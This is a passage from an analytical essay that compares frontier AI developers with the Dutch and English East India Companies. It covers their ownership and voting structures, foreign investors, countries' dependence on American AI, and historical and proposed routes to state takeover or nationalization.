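| Google | Public shareholders of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |

The figures for Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus, as summarized in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share is calculated from their roughly 240 million shares each. OpenAI's percentages will have changed because it has raised more money since publishing them.

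Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares, about 8% of the company, to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Amazon and Google did much better than the new shareholders are likely to, because they bought early. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and its shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price. It also holds notes that it could exchange for more shares at $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Exchanging them all would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a clause in the notes prevents this while it owns more than 12%.

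Foreign owners are harder to count, because a company going public generally has to name only holders of more than 5%. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority invested in the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic (2025) announced that September. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. The Japanese investment company SoftBank is OpenAI's largest foreign owner.

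TSMC's affiliate TSMC Partners also took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, so the affiliate can have bought at most $6 billion, or about half a percent of the company. Foreigners may well own a smaller share of Anthropic than they owned of the East India Company in the 1760s, although nobody outside Anthropic can add up the small stakes.

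### Votes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock that separate profits from votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
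| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | No |

The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic, one of which was empty in October. The four trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist who advises the government on national security, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Their single share lets them choose most of the board. The founders' share has the deciding vote on the remaining directors and on almost everything else.

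Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave them together with 2% to 3% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the share that carries these votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days.

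Investors have long funded companies they do not control. In 1622 a group of Dutch East India Company shareholders accused the directors of enriching themselves and demanded that large investors get a vote on new directors, as English shareholders already did. The Dutch government met some of their demands when it renewed the charter. Buyers of Anthropic's stock have no charter renewal to wait for, but Anthropic warned them in advance that they would generally have no effect on the result of a vote.

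OpenAI has a simpler arrangement, in which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the operating company and can remove them. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation owns a large part of the business it oversees, so it gains when the share price rises. It plans to spend the money on charitable work, but its directors still have to weigh caution against the value of the foundation's main asset. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

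Formal control can fail in a crisis. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Amazon and Google have similar leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A supplier that can delay the chips a company needs may have little need for votes. This limits Anthropic's independence, but the company is still just as subject to American law, since Amazon and Google are American too.

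### A fund without votes and a data center abroad

The investment in Anthropic by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is a good test of whether foreign ownership changes whom a company obeys. Singapore's government makes money if Anthropic does well. Any Class A shares GIC holds carry votes, but the founders can outvote them. Under the June 2026 limits on foreign nationals, GIC's Singaporean staff could not have used Anthropic's best models, although their fund owned part of the company.

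American law also discourages foreign investors from asking for more than a financial stake. Since 2020 the government committee that screens foreign investment has been able to review even a small stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board seat or access to confidential technical information. A purely financial stake faces much less scrutiny.

Still, investors without votes can gain some influence. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei said Anthropic would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf, but he conceded that an investor who might fund the next round gains some soft power over the company. That worry was reasonable when Anthropic needed new investors every few months, but it is less pressing for a company that can raise $93.5 billion from the public.

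A data center abroad raises a different problem, because the host country controls the site. OpenAI is a partner in a large data center project in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. Emirati officials could enter the building or cut off its power, and Emirati courts have authority over what happens there. But the project needs American permission to import Nvidia's best chips, and the people who decide which models run on them work in San Francisco.

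The English company faced a more extreme version of this in 1756, when the nawab of Bengal captured its base at Calcutta. The company sent an army and took the town back a few months later. If the Emirates seized the data center, OpenAI could move its customers to computers elsewhere and ask Washington for help. AI developers have no armed forces of their own, so foreign operations probably make them more dependent on their home state than the company was.

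Changing its home state would be harder for a frontier developer than it was for the Ostend investors, who needed money, experienced captains and a ruler willing to grant a charter. The developer would need to move thousands of staff and find enormous computing capacity elsewhere, probably with chips that need an American export license. The US government could prevent such a move without owning shares in the developer, though there are proposals for it to buy some.

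### Chinese developers

Chinese developers also have foreign owners. Investors who buy Alibaba's stock in New York get part of a Cayman Islands company, which uses contracts to claim the profits of Chinese businesses that Beijing does not let foreigners own directly. SoftBank held about a third of Alibaba when it listed in New York in 2014. Chinese regulators still fined the company $2.8 billion in 2021, despite its foreign owners.

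The Chinese state is often an owner too, and a small stake can give it more power than Amazon gets from a large one. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops its own AI models, and got to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic but cannot elect any directors. Local government funds have also invested in Z.ai. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organization to support the state's intelligence work.

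In 2024 a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company invested in the Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernize China's military. American officials evidently gave more weight to Zhipu's being based in China than to its Saudi funding.

American officials can also give orders to their country's AI developers, so the difference is mostly in how a company can respond. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, while Alibaba accepted its fine from Chinese regulators and thanked them.

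The comparison holds for foreign investors and the home state. Foreign investors could receive a large part of a chartered company's profits without changing which government it had to obey, and the same is true of foreign investors in an AI developer.

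## Countries that depend on foreign AI developers

Asian rulers could expel a chartered company, a power that shareholders in Amsterdam never had. For roughly its first 150 years, the English East India Company traded in India only because Indian rulers let it.

### Trading by permission

The English town at Madras began with a deal of this kind. *From East India Company to Big Tech*, an article on the comparison in the Indian magazine The Week, describes how a company trader named Francis Day got a strip of coast from a local chieftain in the late 1630s. The company could build a fort and govern the settlement itself, and it was exempt from local taxes. In return, the chieftain received tribute, and some of the trade revenue went to local rulers.

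Rulers could also punish a company that overreached. Japan stopped trading with the Dutch company in 1628 after a quarrel over Taiwan, and resumed only after the company handed over the governor responsible. The English company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686. The emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized trading posts and besieged Bombay, and in 1690 he let the company back in after it apologized and paid a fine of 150,000 rupees.

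One ruler's consent could also do other people considerable harm. In 1652 the sultan of Ternate agreed, for a yearly payment, to let the Dutch company cut down clove trees on islands he claimed, which deprived the growers of their income. In 1717 a later Mughal emperor let the English company trade in Bengal without paying duty, in return for 3,000 rupees a year. The emperor barely controlled Bengal by then. Its nawabs lost the revenue and quarreled with the company for decades, partly because company employees claimed the exemption for their private trade.

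The companies needed local people even more than they needed permission. In Madras they worked through bilingual brokers, who advanced money to weavers and took a commission.

The company at first depended on the nawab of Arcot, the overlord of Madras, but debt eventually made him depend on the company. He borrowed heavily from it and its employees, and it lent him more to keep him loyal. In 1791, according to The Week, he sued the company in London over a debt. The court dismissed his claim because it had no jurisdiction over a dispute between two sovereigns. The company went on taking revenue from Arcot until the last nawab died in 1855, when it annexed the territory.

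### How countries get AI now

Few countries have a frontier developer, and few have the computers to support one. Froman reports in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that countries outside the United States and China together host only about 10% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Most people elsewhere sign up for an American product without any involvement from their governments. Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser, says in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States.

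Some governments have signed agreements with developers, mostly through the OpenAI for Countries program. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and does not affect what the government buys. Chile signed a similar memorandum on November 17, 2026. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes plans to train civil servants, try AI on the science ministry's paperwork and advise startups, but the plans commit no one to invest or buy. Malta's agreement gives its citizens a free ChatGPT subscription. Either side could drop an agreement like Chile's at any time, though leaving gets harder once a ministry has rebuilt its work around one company's product.

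A country can also insist on local data centers. Amazon sells Europeans a "sovereign" cloud located in Europe, with a European board and staff. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) questions whether such products provide sovereignty, because American law can still oblige an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

Open-weight models give a country the most independence because nobody can switch them off, but running and updating them still takes people and computers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) models a country's control over AI as a weighted sum of its capacity in data, computing, models and norms. One term multiplies data by computing, so money spent on either does little for a country's control over models while the other is near zero. Singh and Sengupta think India has some capacity in data, computing and norms but is weaker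 in models, although its government has committed about $1.1 billion to its AI program. They also warn that a country that builds its own model can become dependent again through foreign updates and services.

### What the Emirates gave and got

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious agreements, which it made with the American government rather than a developer. Under the partnership of May 2025, it promised to match its spending on American AI infrastructure in the region with investment in the United States. In return it could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. A fifth would go to G42, the builder of the Abu Dhabi data center, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* puts the Emirates'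 total investment pledge at $1.4 trillion over ten years.

The chips took a year to arrive because the US government still had to license every sale. The first license covered only chips that American companies would operate in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of its yearly share. The first batch arrived in May 2026.

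Two months later the department dropped the license requirement for G42, for eight American companies, and for Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that the new rule cites the Emirates' role in the conflict with Iran, and that G42's data centers were full of Chinese technology until two years ago. The Emirates therefore got easy access to American chips only after G42 had moved away from Chinese suppliers and the country had sided with Washington in a war.

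In November 2026 Abu Dhabi, the largest of the emirates, signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education. According to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, AI will help check applications to import food in the first pilot, and officials will make the final decision. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing whether to invest in OpenAI's next financing round.

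| Party | What it gives | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The Emirates and G42 | Land, electricity, a data center campus, investment in the United States | Future investment, and power to the site |
| OpenAI | Models, and help in using them | Access to its models |
| US government | Permission to buy chips | The license exemption, and foreigners' access to American models |

OpenAI also sets conditions. Under its security policy for these partnerships, nobody gets access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and it may judge some models too risky for some places. OpenAI also says that partner countries commit to invest in its data center project in the United States. At Madras, the foreign company paid the host for permission to enter, whereas here the host helps pay for the developer's expansion in its own country.

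If relations broke down, the Emirates would keep the chips it has but could not easily replace them. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a country that buys no new chips loses 84% of its share within two years. Losing access to a model would affect the country the same day.

### The argument in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, which began in Britain with a discussion of existential risk. The New Delhi meeting was about AI's practical impact, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it the first in a country of the Global South.

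Kratsios told the delegates that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, but that they could be sovereign by owning and using the best technology available, preferably American. He said American companies could build them independent AI infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." Four months later Washington made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models, and some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", according to DW. A country that owned its data center would still have lost access to those models.

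India had reason to be wary, since it has no model that rivals the American or Chinese ones. According to Semafor's *New Delhi summit highlights India's AI ambitions*, Amodei told the summit that AI adoption was even more extreme in India than elsewhere, and that "we can do experiments with hundreds of millions of people". He probably meant testing products on a large scale, but the wording was unfortunate in a former colony. The AIDEM, an Indian media platform, cast Elon Musk and Bill Gates as the new Robert Clive.

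The best case for a colonial pattern rests on dependence rather than conquest. South First's *India's AI mela* (2026) argues that colonialism was also about reorganizing knowledge and resources. On that view, a country supplies data and cheap labor, then has to buy the resulting product. Local partners profit from the arrangement, and later governments find they can no longer refuse it. The lack of conquest so far proves little, because the English East India Company also traded by consent for 150 years before the Battle of Plassey. *The Invisible Charter* describes much the same process for AI.

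Some of the evidence for this is strong. Yew and colleagues cite reports that the data company Scale paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, a language of southern India, and that it once cut whole countries off from its platform overnight without explanation. But average incomes in Germany and India differ by more than those rates do, so the pay gap is better evidence that AI companies profit from global inequality than that they cause it.

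AI developers' lack of armies still matters a great deal. Aurangzeb could discipline the East India Company in 1690 because his forces were stronger. After 1757 the nawabs of Bengal could not, because the company's forces were stronger than theirs. No developer can stop India from banning its product. The colonial reading describes the period of trade by permission quite well, but it does not explain how a developer would go from trading by permission to ruling.

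Indians also elected their government, which has invited these companies in. The budget of February 2026 gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve the world from Indian data centers, according to ISAS, a research institute in Singapore. A later parliament could cancel the tax holiday. A government's consent does not mean that everyone gains, as the clove growers found out, but Indian voters can remove a government that bargains badly, whereas the growers could not remove the sultan.

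Having several suppliers protects a country less than it seems to. Indian rulers also had several, and played the English, French and Dutch companies off against one another until the British defeated the French in southern India around 1760. AI developers cannot eliminate their competitors by force, and a country can download Chinese open-weight models for free. But governments can make it hard for a country to use both American and Chinese technology, as the Emirates found. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, during the summit, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

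The most convincing reply, because it has the most direct evidence, is that a developer's home government can overrule the company. Washington held back the Emirates' chips although Nvidia wanted to sell them, and it ordered the shutdown in June over Anthropic's objection. Kyle Chan, a researcher quoted by The Week, thinks technology companies only seem autonomous and are increasingly becoming instruments of state power. On this view, India should worry less about another East India Company than about ordinary pressure from a stronger state.

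The summit did little about that. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States and China both endorsed its declaration. The declaration is not binding, and Kratsios repeated that his government totally rejects global governance of AI.

### Oil concessions

Yew and colleagues propose oil as a better precedent. Under a concession, a ruler gave a foreign company the exclusive right to a territory's oil, usually for a royalty. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, calculated Iran's royalties with formulas so technical that arguments about who should control the oil became arguments about the calculations. In Saudi Arabia, the American-owned company Aramco hired historians and political scientists, who presented it as a partner in building the nation. Yew and colleagues find the same language of partnership in Nvidia's marketing of "sovereign AI".

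The oil-producing countries eventually won control. Saudi Arabia granted its concession in 1933, got half the profits in 1950, and bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. Iran tried to move faster and nationalized its oil in 1951. Foreign companies boycotted it, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow its prime minister. The next year a group of foreign companies took over production. In 1962 the United Nations declared that peoples had permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, which strengthened the legal case for nationalization.

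Ownership did not bring full control, however. Yew and colleagues find that training in the Middle East mostly taught people to operate the foreign companies' machinery, while engineering and research stayed abroad. They suggest that governments measure how much technology they gain from AI deals, as Aramco now scores its suppliers on local wages, training and research. For example, Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, but India's gain depends partly on whether they learned to build AI or only to use Nvidia's tools.

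Oil concessions are a closer match for AI developers than chartered companies are in one important respect, because sovereign states signed the contracts and the foreign companies had their home governments' backing. The comparison is weaker on what the host country can take over. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies offer one. Saudi Arabia's bargaining position improved once foreigners had paid for the wells, since nobody could move the oil. India could nationalize a data center, but it would still need new models from abroad, and the chips would soon be out of date.

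Most countries that use foreign AI are more like the oil importers of 1973. That year Arab producers stopped shipping oil to the United States and the Netherlands, and a year later the main importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to keep reserves. An open-weight model stored on local computers is a fairly good equivalent of an oil reserve. It would keep working in an embargo, though it would fall further behind newer models every month.

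The comparison partly applies to countries that depend on foreign AI developers. These countries deal with the developers by consent, much as Asian rulers dealt with the chartered companies before 1757, but the main threat to them comes from the developer's home government rather than from the developer's own use of force.

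## How states took the companies over, and how long it took

Britain took 101 years to absorb the East India Company, from 1773, when Parliament first reorganized the company's rule in Bengal, to 1874, when the company ceased to exist. This was a slow case of *state absorption*, in which a state takes over a company's powers, its management or the whole company, at once or in steps.

### From 1773 to 1874

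| Year | What the law added or removed | What set it off | Years since the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Added a governor-general and council for Bengal, a royal court in Calcutta, and a duty to show ministers letters from India | The company ran out of money | – |
| 1784 | Added a government board that could overrule the directors on war, revenue and administration | Expensive wars and another request for money | 11 |
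| 1813 | Removed the monopoly of trade with India, except in tea | The charter was expiring | 29 |
| 1833 | Removed the monopoly of tea and the China trade, and closed the company's trading business | The charter was expiring | 20 |
| 1853 | Let the Crown appoint a third of the directors, and replaced their power to hand out civil service posts with examinations | The charter was expiring | 20 |
| 1858 | Moved the territory, army and administration to the Crown | The uprising of 1857 | 5 |
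| 1874 | Dissolved the company, under an Act of the previous year | A buyout date fixed in 1833 | 16 |

The average gap is about 17 years. Three of the seven steps followed a crisis, and three came when the charter ran out.

The first law worked badly because it gave the governor-general, Warren Hastings, only one vote on a council of five, and three members newly arrived from England outvoted him for two years. Parliament did not let a governor-general overrule his council until 1786.

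The law of 1784 worked much better. The board could write orders to India on war and diplomacy, and a secret committee of directors had to sign and forward them even if it disagreed. The directors kept control of trade and the power to hand out jobs, which many of them valued most. Ministers could therefore direct the company's foreign policy without owning any of the company, at least when their letters arrived in time.

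Parliament could have moved faster. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill by Charles James Fox to put the whole company under seven commissioners. Opponents argued that it would give Fox's friends all the jobs in India. George III let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy, and they rejected it. After that, Parliament could pass only a milder law, in 1784, so the slow pace reflected fear of what politicians would do with the company as much as any weakness of the state.

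Shareholders did well out of the later steps. When the East India Company stopped trading in 1833, Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000 a year, paid from Indian taxes. After 40 years Parliament could buy them out at £200 for every £100 of stock, about £12 million in total. The company therefore survived until 1874, although it had governed nothing since 1858.

The takeover of 1858 was quick partly because a government board had already supervised Indian affairs for 74 years. The governor-general, Lord Canning, also stayed on with the new title of viceroy, and the company's directors chose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised the new minister for India. Transferring the army was more difficult. Many of the company's European soldiers objected that the government had moved them to the queen's service without asking, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

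### How the other companies ended

| Company | Charter | Takeover | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | 1796–1800 | Debt after a war with Britain, then revolution at home |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | 1869–70 | Fear of American expansion |
| Royal Niger Company | 1886 | 1899–1900 | Rivalry with France |

For most of the eighteenth century, Phillips and Sharman write, the Dutch company spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade. The war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 made its debts unmanageable, and the company survived on loans that the Dutch state backed. After French troops helped overthrow the old republic in 1795, the new government replaced the directors with a state committee, took over the company's debts and possessions, and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. The state had no time to learn the business, and Britain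 soon captured most of the colonies. The Dutch government began to rule the East Indies directly in earnest only after the Napoleonic Wars.

The Hudson's Bay Company was solvent when it gave up its territory. According to Phillips and Sharman, officials in London and Canada had concluded that it could not stop the United States from taking the land. The company sold its rights for £300,000 and kept trading, eventually as a chain of department stores that closed in 2025. Nobody had consulted the roughly 12,000 people of the Red River settlement, most of them Métis, of mixed Indigenous and European descent. They stopped the incoming governor at the border and formed their own government. Canada had to negotiate with them and create a province it had not planned, Manitoba, and it took possession more than seven months late.

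The Royal Niger Company ruled part of what is now Nigeria for less than fourteen years. Its small private force could not hold off French expeditions, so the British government raised its own regiment for the region and then bought the company's powers for £865,000.

In these last two cases, rivalry between states sped up the takeover. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue the opposite, that a government competing with other powers goes easy on its strongest company. Both can be true, since the effect depends on whether officials think the company is strong enough to compete. If American officials came to believe that AI developers could not keep their models from Chinese spies, competition with China might become an argument for taking control of the developers.

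### The same steps at the pace of AI

Parliament could wait 17 years between laws partly because the company grew slowly. The company's revenue doubled about every 32 years between 1764 and 1853, so Parliament passed about two laws per doubling. But its army doubled about every nine years between 1757 and 1808, so Parliament passed only about one law for every two doublings of the army.

At its recent rate of growth, the computing capacity that the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. The equivalent rate of lawmaking is easy to work out:

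time between steps = (17 years ÷ the company's doubling time) × 9 months

| Company measure | Its doubling time | Equivalent gap between steps for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32 years | About 5 months |
| Army | 9 years | About 17 months |

Computing capacity is only a rough measure of what AI can do, but test scores lead to the same conclusion. The shortest gap in the English sequence was five years, from 1853 to 1858. Even in that time, AI models improving at recent rates would gain twice as much on Epoch AI's index as they did between the first GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

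Parliament's laws came slowly, but each one left the government with more power over the company than before. Washington is keeping up in the number of steps, but those it took in 2026 were weaker. It acted twice against Anthropic; one action partly failed in court and the other lasted eighteen days. It also issued an executive order on testing models and finished a testing framework, but the testing is voluntary.

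The law of 1784 lasted 74 years because it gave a permanent board the power to issue orders on matters that Parliament had not foreseen. A government with a similar law would not need a new one every five months. So a gradual takeover of AI developers is possible in principle, as long as legislators create such a board early and leave later decisions to it. No American law has yet given any agency that kind of general power over AI developers.

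### Steps taken and proposed in 2026

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

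According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the original draft allowed 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness. In the order's text, the 30 days are counted from the release to trusted partners, who may get the model earlier than the public, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release.

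This is weaker than Parliament's 1773 requirement that the directors give ministers copies of their letters from India within two weeks. The order had ruled out a licensing system, but the government could still use an older law to stop a release, as Anthropic found ten days later.

Trump has also considered having the government own part of the developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested this to him in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns could pay for a dividend to American households. In a version that the Financial Times reported in July, and that CTV News covered through Reuters, each leading American developer would put 5% of its stock into a fund. It would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents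 a yearly dividend.

OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated. The government would have to sell the shares to raise that money, which is about $125 per American. If it kept them, it would receive nothing until OpenAI paid dividends, and OpenAI's own documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not part of the talks.

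A government can own part of a company without controlling it. According to a Cato Institute estimate cited by Lichtenberg, the Trump administration already has shares or similar rights in about 20 companies. Its largest investment is in the chipmaker Intel. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the government owns 9.9% of Intel, has no seat on the board, and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A 5% stake in OpenAI on those terms would give the government a claim on profits but none of the power that the board of 1784 had.

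It would still affect how the government behaves. Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told NOTUS that the government might enforce safety rules less strictly if strict enforcement lowered the value of its own shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes a similar point about decisions to hold back a model. Foreign customers might object too. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, expects other countries to demand the same arrangement in return for access to their markets.

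Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to gain control over AI companies as well as money from them. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that the tax fell only on the AI part. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a seven-member board, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would oversee the fund. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, the members could use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt the public.

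The promised payments look unrealistic. Sanders expects about $1,000 per person each year at first, which matches the bill's limit of 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive that much. That is roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms do not make a profit.

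Gaining control of Anthropic could also be difficult because its founders keep a majority of the votes on most matters. Half of the ordinary shares would give the fund only about a quarter of the votes, unless Congress also made the company change its voting rules.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government wait for the companies to collapse before taking them over. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because the best models are nearly interchangeable and lose their value within months. After a collapse, they say, the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their data centers like water or electricity utilities. Researchers would get civil service pay and could leave if they were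 unhappy with it.

This plan comes closest to what happened to the Dutch company, whose failure let the state take it over. But after Anthropic's successful share sale in November, the collapse that the plan depends on looks further away than when the essay appeared in August. The pay rule is also a serious weakness, because it would drive away the researchers the government most needed. At the end of October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization without waiting for a collapse, arguing that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs (Ackerman 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*).

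### The case against, and where the proposals stand

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He argues that competition is how people find out which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

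His argument is strong against merging the developers into one public body, since customers now benefit from having several similar models to choose from. It is weaker against the state taking a small non-voting stake, which would leave the companies competing and would work much like a tax paid in stock. Purser's worry about conflicts of interest is a better objection to such a stake.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also opposes nationalization. He warned in June that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Trump told reporters the same day that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing".

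Little has come of the proposals to take ownership. Trump's advisers could not agree on where the shares should go, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. In early July a person familiar with OpenAI's proposal told Axios that the talks were very preliminary. Trump had ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that the fund still did not exist.

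The Senate sent Sanders's bill to its finance committee on the day he introduced it, and the committee had not acted on it by mid-August, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Could a government seize a developer quickly?

The slow English sequence may be a poor guide to what a modern government would do in an emergency. On December 26, 1917, with freight trains jammed along the East Coast during the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson announced that the government would take over the railroads, and it did so two days later. A law from August 1916 had given him the power to do this in wartime. The owners kept their property and received rent based on their earlier earnings. The government returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, after running them for 26 months and losing more than $1 billion.

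Such a seizure can fail, as one did in the American steel industry in 1952. On April 8, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized this. The Supreme Court ruled against him by 6 to 3 on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. The mills went back to their owners after 55 days, and the strike began at once.

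Both takeovers were much faster than Britain's, so a state can act as fast as AI develops when it has to. Only Wilson had a law authorizing his. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, originally let the president requisition property, but that power expired in 1953. The military conscription law still lets him take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and a court might not apply it to a company whose most valuable property is a set of trained parameters. A president who wanted to seize a developer would therefore be safer asking Congress first, which could take months, though he can order a developer to stop overnight.

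### Learning to run it

When Wilson took over the railroads, their managers and workers kept the trains running under federal orders. Truman's order likewise left the steel companies' presidents in charge of their own mills. In both cases the government took over the right to decide without having to learn how to run the business.

A government that seized an AI developer could do the same for a while, but models go out of date quickly. If research at the leading developer stopped, free open-weight models would probably catch up in six or seven months. The new owners would have about that long to persuade the researchers to stay or find others who could do the work.

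Governments have rarely learned a business quickly. The English Treasury, for example, took decades to learn tax collection. The United States has moved faster when the work was simple. Congress made airport security screening a federal job in November 2001, and within a year the government had hired and trained tens of thousands of screeners. But most people can learn to screen bags in a few weeks, while training a frontier model takes years of experience.

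That could change if AI models came to do most of the research. A government that seized the computers running them could then keep making progress with a much smaller staff. This would make a sudden takeover more practical but also more dangerous, since fewer people would be able to refuse an order.

Until then, a gradual takeover lets officials learn while the company still does the work, which a seizure does not. Officials get thirty days with a model if its developer chooses to submit it, which is a start but does not teach them how to train the next one. The federal testing center would have to grow a great deal before it could do for AI what the board of 1784 did for India.

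The history of state takeover partly applies to AI developers. Crises and rivalry still push governments to take powers from companies in steps, but AI developers change too quickly for a government to spend decades learning to replace them.

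## Public utilities, Standard Oil and defense contractors as rival precedents

Governments have often limited a company's power without taking the company over. American states set electric companies' prices, a federal court split up Standard Oil, and the Pentagon keeps some control over weapons makers by being their biggest customer. People have proposed versions of all three approaches for AI. A useful comparison with the chartered companies covers where the firms got their power, what tied them to the state, what remedy the government used, and how long it took.

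### Natural monopoly and the duty to serve

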